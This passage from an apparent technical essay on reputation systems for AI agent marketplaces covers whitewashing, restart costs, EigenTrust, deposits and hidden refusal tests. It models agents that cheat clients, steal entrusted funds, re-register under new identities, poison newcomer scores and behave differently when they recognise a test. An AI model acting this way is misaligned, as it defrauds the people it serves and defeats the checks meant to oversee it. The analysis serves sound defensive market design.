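To deter a fraud worth $G$, the restart cost must be above $G/d$, so each honest newcomer has to give up at least about $G/d - k$. Honest newcomers therefore lose more when monitoring is weak. At the 30% detection probability used earlier, deterring a $30 fraud requires a restart cost above $100. If newcomers earn $2 a period, every honest entrant goes through 13 periods of low earnings and loses $104. Doubling the detection probability would roughly halve that loss.

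The threat of going back to a newcomer's wages cannot deter large thefts. Even if every theft were detected, an agent with access to an account holding $990 would need to face 124 periods at those wages to be deterred.

The $40 is a loss to society if nobody gets it, which happens when newcomers sit idle and the jobs go undone. If newcomers instead do the same work at a lower price, buyers get the money.

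A low score raises the cost of restarting only if buyers pay or hire less because of it, and only while the score stays low. If one good review brings an agent up to normal earnings, as it could with a buyer who sorts by the score in Quicknode's explorer, $N$ is 1 and restarting costs $9.

### Identities that nobody can replace

Dues become unnecessary if agents can commit to keeping their names. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary verifies each person's identity and issues them at most one such identifier per community, without revealing whose it is. Free names remain available, but players defect against anyone who uses one. Choosing the special identifier therefore shows that its holder expects to keep its record. In the model, cooperation returns to its level under permanent names, without dues for newcomers who use the identifier.

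Even the intermediary need not know which identifier belongs to whom, because a cryptographic method called a blind signature lets it certify an identifier without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to an applicant sealing a letter that names the new identifier in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. An applicant could still get several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities, and the intermediary might guess who owns an identifier that appears right after a request.

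Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame online misconduct on disposable identities, not anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings that give each person one online persona.

A limit of one identifier per AI agent does little when a principal can copy the agent and present the copy as new, so the limit has to apply to principals. But a principal may have good reasons to run several agents, and these would then have to share a record or at least a visible owner. Someone also has to decide how widely one identifier applies. If it covers every agent market, a principal can't escape a bad record by switching markets, but outsiders can also link all of the principal's activities.

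When a new agent can't replace its identifier, a low starting score is no longer needed to deter it from re-registering to escape a bad record. But its quality is still uncertain, because the agent may be incompetent or may be planning one theft so large that it won't need its reputation afterward. Its starting score should be the base rate for agents with the same kind of identifier, which may well be higher than the rate for other newcomers.

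### Treating strangers as recent strangers behaved

A fixed starting score is too harsh when most newcomers are honest and too generous when most are whitewashers. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) adjust the starting score based on recent experience with newcomers. They model file sharing, where users' computers serve files to one another. A user gains 7 points for receiving a file and loses 1 for serving one, so everyone has an incentive to receive files without serving any.

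In the "Stranger Adaptive" policy, each player tracks how many services strangers have recently provided, $g$, and how many they have taken, $t$. The player helps the next stranger with probability $g/t$, or always if the ratio is above 1. Before each update, the player rescales the counts to add up to 10 so that older behaviour counts for less, then adds 1 to $g$ or $t$. The policy counts only strangers' behaviour, whereas the adaptive starting score for web services described earlier used everyone's transactions.

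The simulations began with equal numbers of players who always helped, players who never helped, and players who helped others according to how much those others had given relative to what they had taken. Players could switch to strategies that seemed to score better. Those who never helped took a new name after every transaction. The policies towards strangers that the reciprocating players used led to very different results:

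| Policy towards strangers | Players share all records | Players know only their own dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |
| Never help | Works | Cooperation fails |
| Stranger Adaptive | Works as well, until turnover is about 10% a round | Works much better than never helping |

A policy of never helping strangers fails without shared records because reciprocating players help only those who have already helped them. Two honest players who meet as strangers refuse each other, so they never start cooperating. In further simulations, the policy failed even with shared records if nobody in the initial population helped unconditionally. The adaptive policy avoids this cold-start deadlock by giving strangers some help until they abuse it.

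The published scores are averages over all players, so they don't show how honest newcomers fared, but the update rule shows how easily a whitewasher could lower their chance of getting help. If $g$ and $t$ both start at 5, the player always helps at first. After a whitewasher has taken one service, the chance of help falls to 83%. After five it is 45%, and after ten it is 24%, which is also the chance for the next honest newcomer. The whitewasher needs about 22 requests to get those ten services, because refusals become more common, but new names are free and the whitewasher gains from every service.

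A longer memory slows this down. If the counts add up to 100 instead of 10, ten stolen services lower the chance of help only to 83%. But the policy would then react just as slowly to a real wave of whitewashers.

In the file-sharing model, the damage is fairly easy to repair, since five services provided by strangers bring the rate back to almost 100%. Strangers can provide them because serving a file doesn't require anyone's trust. An agent that sells its work, however, can show good conduct only after a buyer has hired it, so a rate below what buyers accept would tend to stay there. An established agent could have an interest in pushing the rate that low, because it would keep competitors out.

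A shared registry would also make the attack easier. Each player in these simulations kept a private rate, so an attacker had to spoil the rates one at a time. If a registry published a single rate for all newcomers, ten bad transactions would affect every buyer at once. The registry could limit the damage by counting only jobs above a certain value, or by keeping separate rates for different kinds of newcomer.

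An attacker could also push the rate up before exploiting it. This gains little in the simulations, where all services are the same size. In a market where jobs differ in size, a principal could use a few fresh identities to do small jobs well, raising the starting score, and then enter with another identity to steal from a large job. Weighting outcomes by job value would make this harder.

### When cheating pays an established agent

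In the restart example, the sum that the agent could steal did not depend on its reputation. In practice, buyers entrust more to an agent with a good record, so the record increases both what the agent can lose and what it can take. Gatta and colleagues study this conflict using the reputation level $F$ and maturity $M$ from their cold-start model. The business that buyers entrust to the agent each period is $v(F,M)$, which rises with both $F$ and $M$. An increase in either one adds more business when the other is higher.

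Each period the agent either works honestly or cheats once and restarts. Leaving aside the deposits that the model also allows, the values of the two choices are

$$V_{\text{honest}} = f\,v(F,M) - c + \beta V(\text{next state})$$

$$V_{\text{cheat}} = \theta\,v(F,M) - \kappa + \beta V(\text{restart state})$$

Here $f$ is the agent's fee as a share of the business, $\theta$ is the share it can steal, $c$ is the cost of doing good work and $\kappa$ is the direct cost of re-entering. $V$ is the value of being in a given state and choosing well from then on. The factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a dollar next period is worth today. It is closer to 1 when clients arrive often, because the next period comes sooner.

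The numerical baseline has a 6% fee, a stealable share of 70% and a re-entry cost of 0.05. Business is $v=\sqrt{FM}$, and a new identity starts with both $F$ and $M$ at 0.01. If the best possible agent handles $100 a period, re-entry costs $5 and a newcomer handles $1.

Gatta and colleagues derive an exact threshold for the limiting case in which reputations hardly change from one period to the next. With $\beta=0.9$, the best agent's earnings of $6 a period are worth $60 today. If it cheats, it takes $70, pays $5 to re-enter and keeps a newcomer's income worth about $0.50, for a total of $65.50, so it does better by cheating. An agent handling $20 has an honest future worth $12 and would get only about $9.50 by cheating. With these parameters, agents do better by staying honest until they handle about $45 of business a period, and above that level, which includes the most trusted agents,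 they gain by cheating.

With $\beta=0.95$, the best agent's honest future is worth $120 and cheating still yields only about $66, so no agent cheats. Without deposits, more reputation makes cheating more attractive if $\theta(1-\beta)$ is above $f$ and less attractive if it is below. With this fee and stealable share, the two are equal when $\beta$ is about 0.914.

The same limiting case also gives a rule for newcomers. Suppose a newcomer handles $s$ dollars a period. If it cheats, it takes 70% of $s$ instead of 6%, then pays $5 for a new identity and starts again from the same position. Cheating is more profitable than honesty when the extra 64% of $s$ exceeds $5, which happens when $s$ is above about $7.80. A newcomer trusted with more than that should cheat and re-register every period, however much it values the future. A low starting score therefore makes restarting expensive for established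 agents and also keeps a newcomer's extra gain from cheating below the price of a new identity.

The limiting case is severe because an agent that restarts never rebuilds its reputation. If newcomers can rise quickly, an established agent loses less by restarting, but a newcomer has more to look forward to and can be trusted with somewhat more than $7.80. Gatta and colleagues therefore also solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 values each for score and maturity. When a reputation moves 0.1% of the way to its new value each period, the formula's boundary between honesty and cheating almost matches the numerical one. The two boundaries diverged as that rate rose to 1%, 10% and 20%, and in some parts of the grid a higher reputation no longer meant more temptation to cheat.

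The numerical results also compare cheating that forces an agent to start again under a new identity with cheating that leaves it with the same name and a bad rating. Cheating was generally profitable at fewer reputation levels when the agent had to start again, because an established agent loses far more business that way. For example, if an agent has a score and maturity of 0.9 and the latest period counts for 10%, one terrible rating lowers its score to 0.81, hardly changes its maturity and reduces its business by about 5%. Under a new name, it would lose 99% of its business. Such an agent has no reason to whitewash, so lowering the starting score doesn't deter it from cheating. To deter it, the operator would have to make a serious incident count for much more than one bad review.

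These results come from chosen parameters, not data from an agent market. In the model, cheating always leads to the penalty, so no fraud goes undetected. Ratings depend only on the quality of the work, with no luck, lies or forged reviews. The agent also has only one identity at a time, and the case of several at once is left as an extension.

That last omission matters because agents are easy to copy. Suppose the principal of the agent that earns $10 a period has a spare identity that has already served its five periods as a newcomer. If each identity brings in its own $10 a period, losing one still costs $41, however many spares there are. But if there is demand for only $10 of the principal's work a period in total, the spare can take over as soon as the first identity is exposed. The principal then loses little more than the cost of preparing another spare, and may even have earned $2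 a period while preparing it.

### When a low start deters fraud and when it only taxes entry

A conservative start deters a fraud when the expected loss from detection exceeds the gain. That loss depends on the agent's cheapest option after detection, which may not be restarting in the same market. The agent might keep its name and accept the bad rating, as in the example above, or move to another registry that gives newcomers $8 a period. It might also buy an established identity, which ERC-8004 permits because its identities are transferable tokens. If one is for sale at $15, restarting costs $15, whatever dues the market imposes on newcomers.

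The agent must also plan to stay. If newcomers earn $2 a period, an agent that wants to work for only two more periods loses $17 by restarting, so a $30 fraud pays even if detection is certain. Honesty is the better choice only if the agent wants to work for at least four more periods. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by having players leave at random times they can't predict. They note that in the economist Steven Tadelis's work, the chance to sell a name on leaving can keep its owner honest until the end. Transferable identities could therefore help keep agents honest when they are about to quit, but could also make it easier for cheaters to return by buying another agent's identity.

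The burden of the tax depends largely on turnover. The $40 of lost earnings is 4% of what an honest agent would earn over 100 periods, but 80% of what it would earn over five. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (2006), Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that a penalty on everyone who joins works in many scenarios and significantly harms the system's performance only when turnover is high. In Friedman and Resnick's formula, too, the loss from dues grows with the share of players replaced each period. A low starting score therefore does less harm in a market for long-running agents than in one where principals create an agent for a single project and then delete it.

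Low starting scores may also drive away honest newcomers rather than fraudsters. An honest agent that expects to earn $30 over its lifetime won't enter if it first has to give up $40, but a fraudster that expects to steal $500 will. If low starting scores are the market's only defence against large thefts, the newcomers who enter could be worse on average than if starting scores were higher.

Deterrence also requires somebody to respond to the loss. Yang and colleagues point out that a seller run by a language model does not calculate rationally, as the theory assumes. In their simulated market, the prompt to reconsider produced self-correcting reasoning, but telling the models about the reputation rule alone did not. A principal who watches the accounts may still respond by replacing or re-instructing an agent that keeps losing its identity. Starting scores are therefore more likely to deter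 agents whose principals follow their earnings than agents that run unattended.

Low starting scores deter misconduct only if it might be detected. If no one would notice an agent copying its clients' data, the agent's expected loss from copying is zero, however much a restart costs. Starting newcomers at $2 a period instead of $8 would then cost each honest newcomer an additional $30 without deterring any copying.

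## Evidence carried over from owners, references and entry tests

An operator could avoid giving some honest newcomers a low starting score by learning about them before their first job. It can check who owns an agent, read references from earlier clients, look at how similar agents behaved, or test the agent itself.

### What a verified owner adds

To check that an owner controls a web domain, a registry typically gives the owner a random string to publish there and then looks it up. If the string appears, the owner controlled the domain on that day. The check doesn't reveal who the owner is. Because domains are cheap, it also adds little to the cost of restarting under a new name. A legal identity check, which compares documents or a company number with official records, gives a victim someone to sue and lets the registry recognise an owner who returns with another agent.

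Neither check shows how the agent behaves, since a well-known company can still run a badly built agent. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, note that the identity certificates used in access-control systems may entitle a holder to use a resource but give a buyer no information about whether the holder will deliver reliable work.

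Verifying an agent's owner can change the estimate of its conduct if bad owners are less willing to identify themselves. Suppose 10% of newcomers are bad, and 80% of good newcomers have a verified owner but only 40% of bad ones do. Then 5.3% of verified newcomers are bad, compared with 25% of unverified ones. If the registry makes verification compulsory and bad owners pass by using shell companies or borrowed identities, the figure for verified newcomers returns to 10%. Measuring the share of bad agents among verified newcomers is therefore safer than giving them a fixed bonus.

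*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes a fixed bonus for agents that sign their requests. SwarmScore is one company's scoring system for agent marketplaces. The September draft gives 150 of its 1,000 points to an agent that has a valid signing key and signs at least 90% of its requests. The key shows that the same key holder sent the requests, but not who that is. An agent's first successful browser task adds 3 points and its first settled payment adds 6, so signing requests is worth as much as 25 payments.

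A verified owner is more useful for deterrence. In the earlier restart example, an agent that cheated and re-registered gave up $40 in earnings. If one incident puts all five of an owner's agents back on newcomers' terms, the owner gives up $200. This works only if the registry knows which agents have the same owner, and it adds no deterrence for an owner with only one agent.

The owner's other agents may also be direct evidence about a new one. In FIRE, the trust model that Huynh and colleagues describe, each agent's owner writes rules for such relationships. Each rule sets an expected performance between −1 and 1 and a level of influence between 0 and 1. In one example, an ordinary seller gets −0.2 with an influence of 0.3, because buyers expect slightly lower quality than agreed. In another, an agent of the same owner gets 1 for honesty with an influence of 1. The rules are based on the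 owner's beliefs instead of data, and a rule about the owner's own agents doesn't help in judging a stranger.

### References that the newcomer chooses

*Certified Reputation* (2006), by the same researchers, proposes that agents carry their own references. After each job, the agent asks the client for a signed rating and keeps the ones it likes. A prospective buyer later asks to see the agent's ratings for some quality of the service, checks the signatures and averages the ratings, giving recent ones more weight. The buyer doesn't need to track down earlier clients or rely on a central registry.

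Huynh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market with 100 providers and 500 consumers. Consumers who relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than consumers with references did after five. The simulation assumed that clients write honest references. It also counted the consumer's interactions, so it shows that references help a new buyer choose among providers that already have clients. References can also help a seller that has worked elsewhere, but Agent A has never worked and so has none. Almoaber later added the agent's role in its society to the certificate. This would give an agent without ratings something to show, but someone would have to vouch for the role.

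Because the agent selects its references, Huynh and colleagues expect them to overstate its performance. How much they overstate it depends on how many ratings the agent left out. Suppose good agents succeed in 90% of jobs and mediocre ones in 60%, and a newcomer presents five perfect references. If it has done only five jobs, a good agent had a 59% chance of this result and a mediocre one an 8% chance, so the references multiply the odds that it is good rather than mediocre by 7.6. If it picked them from ten jobs, nearly all good agents and 83% of mediocre ones could have produced five, so the factor falls to 1.2. A single good reference from a job that the *buyer* picked at random would be stronger evidence, with a factor of 1.5.

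A buyer who does not know how many jobs the agent did should therefore give its references very little weight. That number would be easier to establish if every contract required the client to send the registry a copy of the rating. Huynh and colleagues suggest making references a standard part of the contract, though their aim is to stop clients from refusing to write them.

A marketplace can also prevent selective omission by signing a summary of all the agent's jobs. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) describes a certificate of this kind that an agent can take to other marketplaces. The example certificate lists 80 browser tasks in the past 90 days, 76 of them successful. The agent can't remove the four failures without invalidating the signature, but it can still choose not to show the certificate. The March version of the draft signs with a secret key that the checker must also have, so anyone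 able to check a certificate could forge one. The V2 draft uses Ed25519, which has separate keys for signing and checking.

### Vouching that starts from trusted agents

References are worth more if the buyer already has reason to trust the people who wrote them. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks, calculates everyone's score from this idea. Users of such networks (peers) sometimes pass off fake files as real ones, so each peer $i$ keeps a count $s_{ij}$ of its good downloads from peer $j$ minus its bad ones. EigenTrust replaces negative counts with 0 and scales the rest so that each peer's opinions add up to 1:

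$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

The designers also choose some pre-trusted peers. If there are three, $p_i$ is 1/3 for each of them and 0 for everyone else. A peer that has no positive opinions of its own takes over these values as its opinions. The scores $t_i$ come from repeating the following step until they settle:

$$t_i \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_j c_{ji}\,t_j + a\,p_i$$

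Here $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that always goes straight to the pre-trusted peers. In a simulation with 1,000 peers, fewer than ten repetitions were enough.

Hori's ranking of agents by delegated jobs is similar, but its last term is the same for every agent, so even a brand-new Sybil identity has a little reputation to pass on. In EigenTrust, a newcomer has a score of 0, and praise from other zero-score peers doesn't raise it, however many there are. If $a$ is 0.2 and a peer with a score of 0.3 places a tenth of its trust in the newcomer, the newcomer gets $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.024$.

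The result depends heavily on the choice of pre-trusted peers. Suppose a ring of fraudsters trust only one another and no outsider trusts them, and let $T$ be their combined score. If none of them is pre-trusted, the formula gives $T = (1-a)T$, so $T$ is 0 however many identities they create. If one of the three pre-trusted peers belongs to the ring, then $T = (1-a)T + a/3$, so $T$ is 1/3 whatever the value of $a$, and the ring holds a third of all the trust in the network. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and leave better selection methods to later research.

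A ring without a pre-trusted member can still earn trust from outsiders if some of its members provide real files. Those members can then pass the trust to members who provide fakes. If honest peers place just 2% of their trust in the ring and $a$ is 0.1, the ring ends up with 15% of all trust, because its members keep passing it to each other. Raising $a$ to 0.5 reduces the ring's share to 2%, but makes scores depend more on the designers' choices and less on experience. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack that combines two kinds of malicious peers.

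EigenTrust did well against simpler attackers. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers that always uploaded fake files but did not coordinate. Even when malicious peers made up 70% of the network, only about 10% of downloads were fake, and most of those came from honest peers' mistakes.

The main drawback for newcomers is that a score of 0 can also mean a bad record. Kamvar and colleagues reserve a 10% chance of selection for peers with a score of 0 so that newcomers can prove themselves, but known cheats share that chance. A peer's score depends on who trusts it, not on whom it trusts, so an established peer loses nothing directly by vouching for a fraudster. An agent registry that copied the method would need to add a penalty for bad recommendations.

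EigenTrust scores also can't serve as a newcomer's success rate. They are shares of a fixed total, so two peers with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre. A buyer who needs to be 99% sure an agent will do a job honestly would need separate data on how often agents with a given score behave well.

### Judging a newcomer by similar agents

A newcomer without references still has visible features, such as its developer and the model it runs on. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) further developed their 2010 approach, in which agents learn stereotypes from such features. A buyer records the features of its past partners and how each behaved, fits a regression model to those records, and uses it to predict how a stranger will behave. Buyers can also share these predictions, so a buyer with no experience can start from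 another buyer's.

Burnett and colleagues report that stereotypes complement existing trust models when direct experience and other agents' reports are scarce. Stereotypes can also help reveal bias in those reports. A reporting agent that consistently rates agents with a certain feature lower than other evidence supports may be prejudiced against them or trying to harm competitors.

The prediction can serve as the base rate $a$ in the scoring formula, which the agent's own record gradually replaces. It deserves more weight when the agents in the group are more alike. Exact copies, with the same model, prompt and tools, are practically one system. A buyer learns about as much about the software from ten copies with 100 clean monitored jobs each as from one copy with 1,000. The copies also share the same flaws, so an input that makes one leak data will probably work on the others, and splitting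 a sensitive project among ten copies does not spread the risk much.

Sharing only a model is a weaker reason for agents to share a score. In Yang and colleagues' simulated market, fabrication rates differed between models but also depended on incentives and prompts. Agents built on the same model can therefore behave very differently if their instructions and incentives differ.

Agents from the same developer may share testing and motives, but a registry may not know who the developer is. Some of the largest registrants are platforms that create identities for their users. If a scoring system treated the registering account as the developer, it could give thousands of unrelated owners the same reputation.

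Principals can also imitate features that raise the starting score. If agents with a certain model start at 0.9, a fraudster can name that model in the registration file, which nobody checks. Requiring evidence that the agent runs the model, such as a hardware attestation, would prevent the false claim, but the fraudster could still run that model with malicious instructions.

Honest agents in a bad group suffer for what others did. Imagine that 100 newcomers use the same cheap development kit, and that 70 of them do their jobs well while 30 never do. If each newcomer starts with the group's score of 0.7, buyers who require 0.8 reject all 100. If half of the good ones then switch to another kit or give up, only 35 of the remaining 65, or 54%, are good. Buyers who check the group's record later will find it even worse than they thought, because their rejections drove good agents away.

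A good agent can raise its score above the group's base rate more easily when the group's record has a low weight. With a base rate of 0.70 and a prior weight of 2, one good outcome raises the score to 0.80. With a weight of 20, reaching 0.80 takes ten good outcomes. But no buyer using this threshold will give the agent its first job, so its first good outcome has to come from somewhere else.

### What an entry test adds

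The operator can gather evidence about a newcomer by testing it, either in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm) or with a test job that looks like a real one. An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results can overstate how well it will behave with clients.

Stone proposes hidden tests, called canaries, to measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests. The marketplace opens a separate session at its own expense, supplies three to five turns of realistic conversation and then makes the harmful request. The agent passes if it refuses, gets half credit if it hedges and fails if it complies. Software first looks for telltale phrases in the answer, and a panel of at least three language models votes on the unclear cases. The marketplace keeps a library of at least 50 requests and replaces some of them each month to stop agents from memorising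 them.

In the standard version, the tests begin once all of an operator's agents together have had 25 payments or 50 browser tasks within 90 days, or one payment of at least $5,000, so they are not entry tests. A busy operator's new agent is therefore eligible for testing immediately, while a new operator's agent is labelled "Not Yet Evaluated". Counting by operator prevents operators from avoiding the tests by spreading work over many agents. Stone also outlines a stricter version for fields such as finance and healthcare, which tests every agent from its first session and costs three to five times as much.

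Passing the tests changes a newcomer's treatment only slightly. SwarmScore uses the score to decide how much of a payment to hold until the agent delivers:

| What the new agent has | Score out of 1,000 | Held from a $1,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $1,000 |
| Signed requests | 150 | $880 |
| Signed requests and perfect test results | 250 | $800 |

An agent with 250 points is still in the lowest tier, which in Stone's original version covers agents that are "unproven, unreliable, or new".

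Each test is weighted from 0.3 to 1.5, with higher weights for failures that could do more harm. The safety score is the agent's weighted points divided by the maximum, times 100. Stone's worked example has 12 tests, 9.0 points and a maximum of 12.0, for a score of 75. But the listed tests' weights add up to 10.1, so by Stone's formula the score should be 89.

An agent gets a tested score after as few as ten tests, which leaves a lot of uncertainty even if it passes them all. An agent that would comply with 26% of the requests it should refuse has a 5% chance of refusing ten in a row. The marketplace would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching an agent that would comply with 1% of them. The tests also cover only requests like those in the library, so an agent could score 100 and still delete a client's files by mistake.

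Nobody has yet shown that the safety score predicts conduct. Stone treats this as an assumption to check after 90 days of operation by comparing agents' scores with their incidents. If the scores explain less than 30% of the variation ($r^2$ below 0.3), it plans a full review of the test library. Agents without enough tests get a provisional safety score of up to 70, calculated from their success at ordinary tasks and payments, and an agent with no jobs gets 0. The profile labels this score "inferred", which helps because being good at paid work is little evidence that an agent refuses harmful requests.

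A test result is easier to interpret if the record shows how strict the test was. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes storing every result with the type of task, the method of verification and its strength. Of three ways to check code, it ranks automated analysis as the weakest, followed by running tests and then review by an expert who tries to break the code. It also keeps a separate record, or reputation card, for each type of work, so success at fixing bugs doesn't raise an agent's score for security audits.

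Chishti and colleagues give the example of a security audit of a contract that holds $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. A newer candidate has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and 85% of the audits succeeded under expert review. A single overall score would probably favour the first candidate, but Chishti and colleagues would ignore the debugging tasks and choose the second.

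Their strength levels are ranked but have no numerical values, so a formula can't use them directly. Planting known flaws and measuring the share each method catches would supply those values. Suppose scanners catch 10% of planted flaws and experts catch 70%, and the scanners found no fault in the first candidate's ten tasks. Those ten tasks then count as one good outcome, while the second candidate's audits count as about 18 good outcomes and 4.5 bad ones. If both candidates start at 0.5 with a prior weight of 2, the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.77. The first candidate's uncertainty is eight times as high.

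*AgentReputation* proposes a design but does not evaluate it, and it leaves open how to treat newcomers. It suggests demonstration tasks and sandboxed first jobs as possible approaches. Recording how strong each check was would at least stop a newcomer from presenting a pass on an easy automated test as if an expert had examined its work.

### When carried-over evidence expires

All of this evidence describes an agent at one point in time. The owner can later sell the identity, replace the model or connect new tools, and each change affects different evidence:

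| Evidence | Identity sold | Model replaced | Tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified owner | Describes the seller, not the buyer | Still valid | Still valid |
| References | Software may be the same, but the new owner's aims may differ | Describe a different system | Don't cover the new tools |
| Similar agents | Needs a new comparison if the owner was one of the features | Needs a new comparison | Needs a new comparison if tools were among the features |
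| Test results | Valid until the new owner changes something | Describe a different system | Don't cover the new tools |

Expiry dates solve part of this problem. SwarmScore's example certificate is valid for seven days, and in a mailing-list post Stone presented expiry as an answer to stale credentials. But an owner can replace a model in minutes and keep using the old certificate until it expires. Giving old references less weight, as FIRE does, isn't enough either. If all of an agent's references are equally old, reducing their weights equally leaves the average unchanged, so perfect references from last year still produce a perfect average. The references also have to lose weight relative to the base rate as they age.

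When the registry does learn of a change, it can erase the agent's record, keep a fraction of it or test the agent again. Suppose an agent has 98 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, with a base rate of 0.9 and a prior weight of 2. Its owner replaces the model, and the new version fails every job:

| Share of the record kept | Score after the change | Uncertainty | Failures until the score is below 0.8 |
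|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.02 | 23 |
| One tenth | 0.97 | 0.17 | 3 |
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |

Keeping only a tenth of an agent's record after an update hardly changes its score, but the agent then loses its buyers after 3 failures instead of 23. This exposes bad updates quickly and does little damage to the standing of agents whose updates are good. The right fraction depends on how well old records predict behaviour after an update, which an operator could measure from agents that have already been updated.

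A full reset protects buyers best in this example, but it also penalises useful updates. An owner who would lose $40 by starting again has a reason to delay a security fix, or to install it without telling the registry. A reset also helps agents with bad records. An agent with 20 good and 80 bad outcomes scores 0.21, and erasing its record would raise that to 0.90, so its owner could escape the bad record by announcing an update. Even partly discounting the old record would raise the score to 0.32. The registry should never let a change of software increase an agent's score before new evidence comes in.

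Retesting provides evidence about the new version, but a short test can miss a moderate change. If an update raises the failure rate from 2% to 10%, the agent still has a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row. With 50 tests that chance falls to 0.5%, but an agent whose failure rate is still 2% would also fail at least one of them 64% of the time. The operator should therefore compare the number of failures before and after the update instead of requiring a perfect result. Testing also can't show what a new owner intends to do.

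Stone's V2 draft marks a safety score as provisional for 30 days after the marketplace detects a major model update. But an agent may do no monitored jobs and take no tests in those 30 days, which would leave no new evidence about its safety. It would be better to end the provisional status after a set number of new results than after a set number of days.

When an agent's model is replaced, partly discounting its reputation and then retesting it is usually better than a full reset. An agent that gains a new tool may need to be tested only on that tool before it gets permission to use it. A sale calls for a new identity check, and the new owner should not inherit credit that came from the seller's identity or the seller's other agents. Fully resetting the agent's reputation at a sale would stop cheats from buying a good name, but it would also remove the resale value that can keep an owner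 honest until they leave.

These rules work only if the registry can detect the change. A transfer of an ERC-8004 token is public, but if an owner hands over the private key to the account that holds it, the ledger will show no transfer. Replacing the model behind the same web address also leaves no trace on the ledger. Unless the registry can independently check which software is running, it has to rely on owners to report changes, and owners with something to hide are less likely to report them.

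## Entry fees, deposits and warranties

A newcomer with no references or test results can still put money at risk. It can pay a nonrefundable entry fee or leave a deposit that it loses if someone proves misconduct. It can also attach a warranty to a single claim, such as "this dataset contains no duplicates", and compensate the buyer if the claim is false.

An entry fee deters some abuse even if nobody monitors the agents. At $5 per identity, a principal who wants 1,000 Sybil identities has to pay $5,000 before any of them does a job. The fee also makes it more expensive to restart under a new identity after a fraud. But an agent whose frauds go unnoticed has no reason to restart, so it pays the fee only once, however often it cheats.

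A deposit deters misconduct only if someone is likely to detect and prove it. Like the restart cost, the deposit has to be above $100 to deter a $30 fraud that has a 30% chance of detection, but an honest newcomer gets it back. If the newcomer's principal could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, leaving $100 with the operator for six months costs the principal $5. The operator has to keep the deposit until most incidents would have surfaced. Otherwise, an agent can cheat, withdraw its money and leave before the evidence arrives.

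To use a warranty, the buyer has to discover that one specific claim was false, which is usually easier than proving misconduct in general. But the warranty covers only that claim, so an agent can honour a warranty on delivery time and still copy its client's data.

Many designs add escrow, where a third party holds the buyer's payment until the work passes a check. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026, in which the client pays in advance and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. The only drawback for an honest newcomer is delayed payment. But escrow protects only the price of the job. If a $10 job gives an agent access to an account holding $990, escrow can return the $10 but not the $990.

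Some proposals for AI agents combine these methods. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) would require agents in critical roles, such as checking assets or legal compliance, to leave a deposit when they join. Another AI agent assesses their conduct, and its findings can trigger a contract that takes some or all of the deposit. An agent that loses its whole deposit may have to pay another, and perhaps pass a new review, before it can return. This system depends on the assessing agent's accuracy, because its mistakes can cost honest agents money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead of cash, but leaves the detailed design to later work.

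### How large a deposit has to be

Gatta and colleagues also add deposits to their restart model. Suppose that an agent must deposit $z$ dollars for every dollar of business it handles, and that tying up a dollar for one period costs it $a$. With the fee $f$, stealable share $\theta$ and re-entry cost $\kappa$ as before, honest work then earns $fv - azv$, while cheating yields $\theta v - zv - \kappa$. Cheating brings in less than honest work, even for an agent that doesn't care about its future income, when

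$$z > \frac{\theta - f - \kappa/v}{1-a}$$

With the earlier baseline (a 6% fee, a 70% stealable share and $5 to re-enter), the best agent, which handles $100, has to deposit $59 if tying up money costs nothing. If tying up money is expensive, honest work is less profitable, so the deposit must be larger. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a market could reduce this cost by investing the deposits and paying agents a return.

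That figure assumes certain detection. The same arithmetic gives the deposits needed when only 30% of frauds come to light and an undetected cheat keeps its identity:

| Business handled per period | Deposit if detection is certain | Deposit if detection is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $0 | $10 |
| $20 | $8 | $38 |
| $50 | $27 | $102 |
| $100 | $59 | $208 |

When monitoring is weak, the most trusted agent needs a deposit of about twice the value of the business it handles. An agent that handles only $7 needs little or no deposit, which is one reason to start newcomers with small amounts.

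### How AgentValve turns a fee into a payment limit

AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues propose, limits how much money other agents can have at risk with a newcomer, rather than giving the newcomer a starting score. The newcomer pays an entry fee to get its first limit.

The system is a network of one-way trust links, each with a capacity in money. A $40 link from agent B to agent H means B is willing to risk $40 on H. At launch, the designers choose a few trusted agents, called roots, and give them links to some other agents. Each root can also set aside a budget for new providers.

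Suppose a new provider, M, picks a root and pays a nonrefundable $15 fee. If the root has at least $15 left in its budget, the system creates a $15 link from the root to M without anyone having to examine or approve M.

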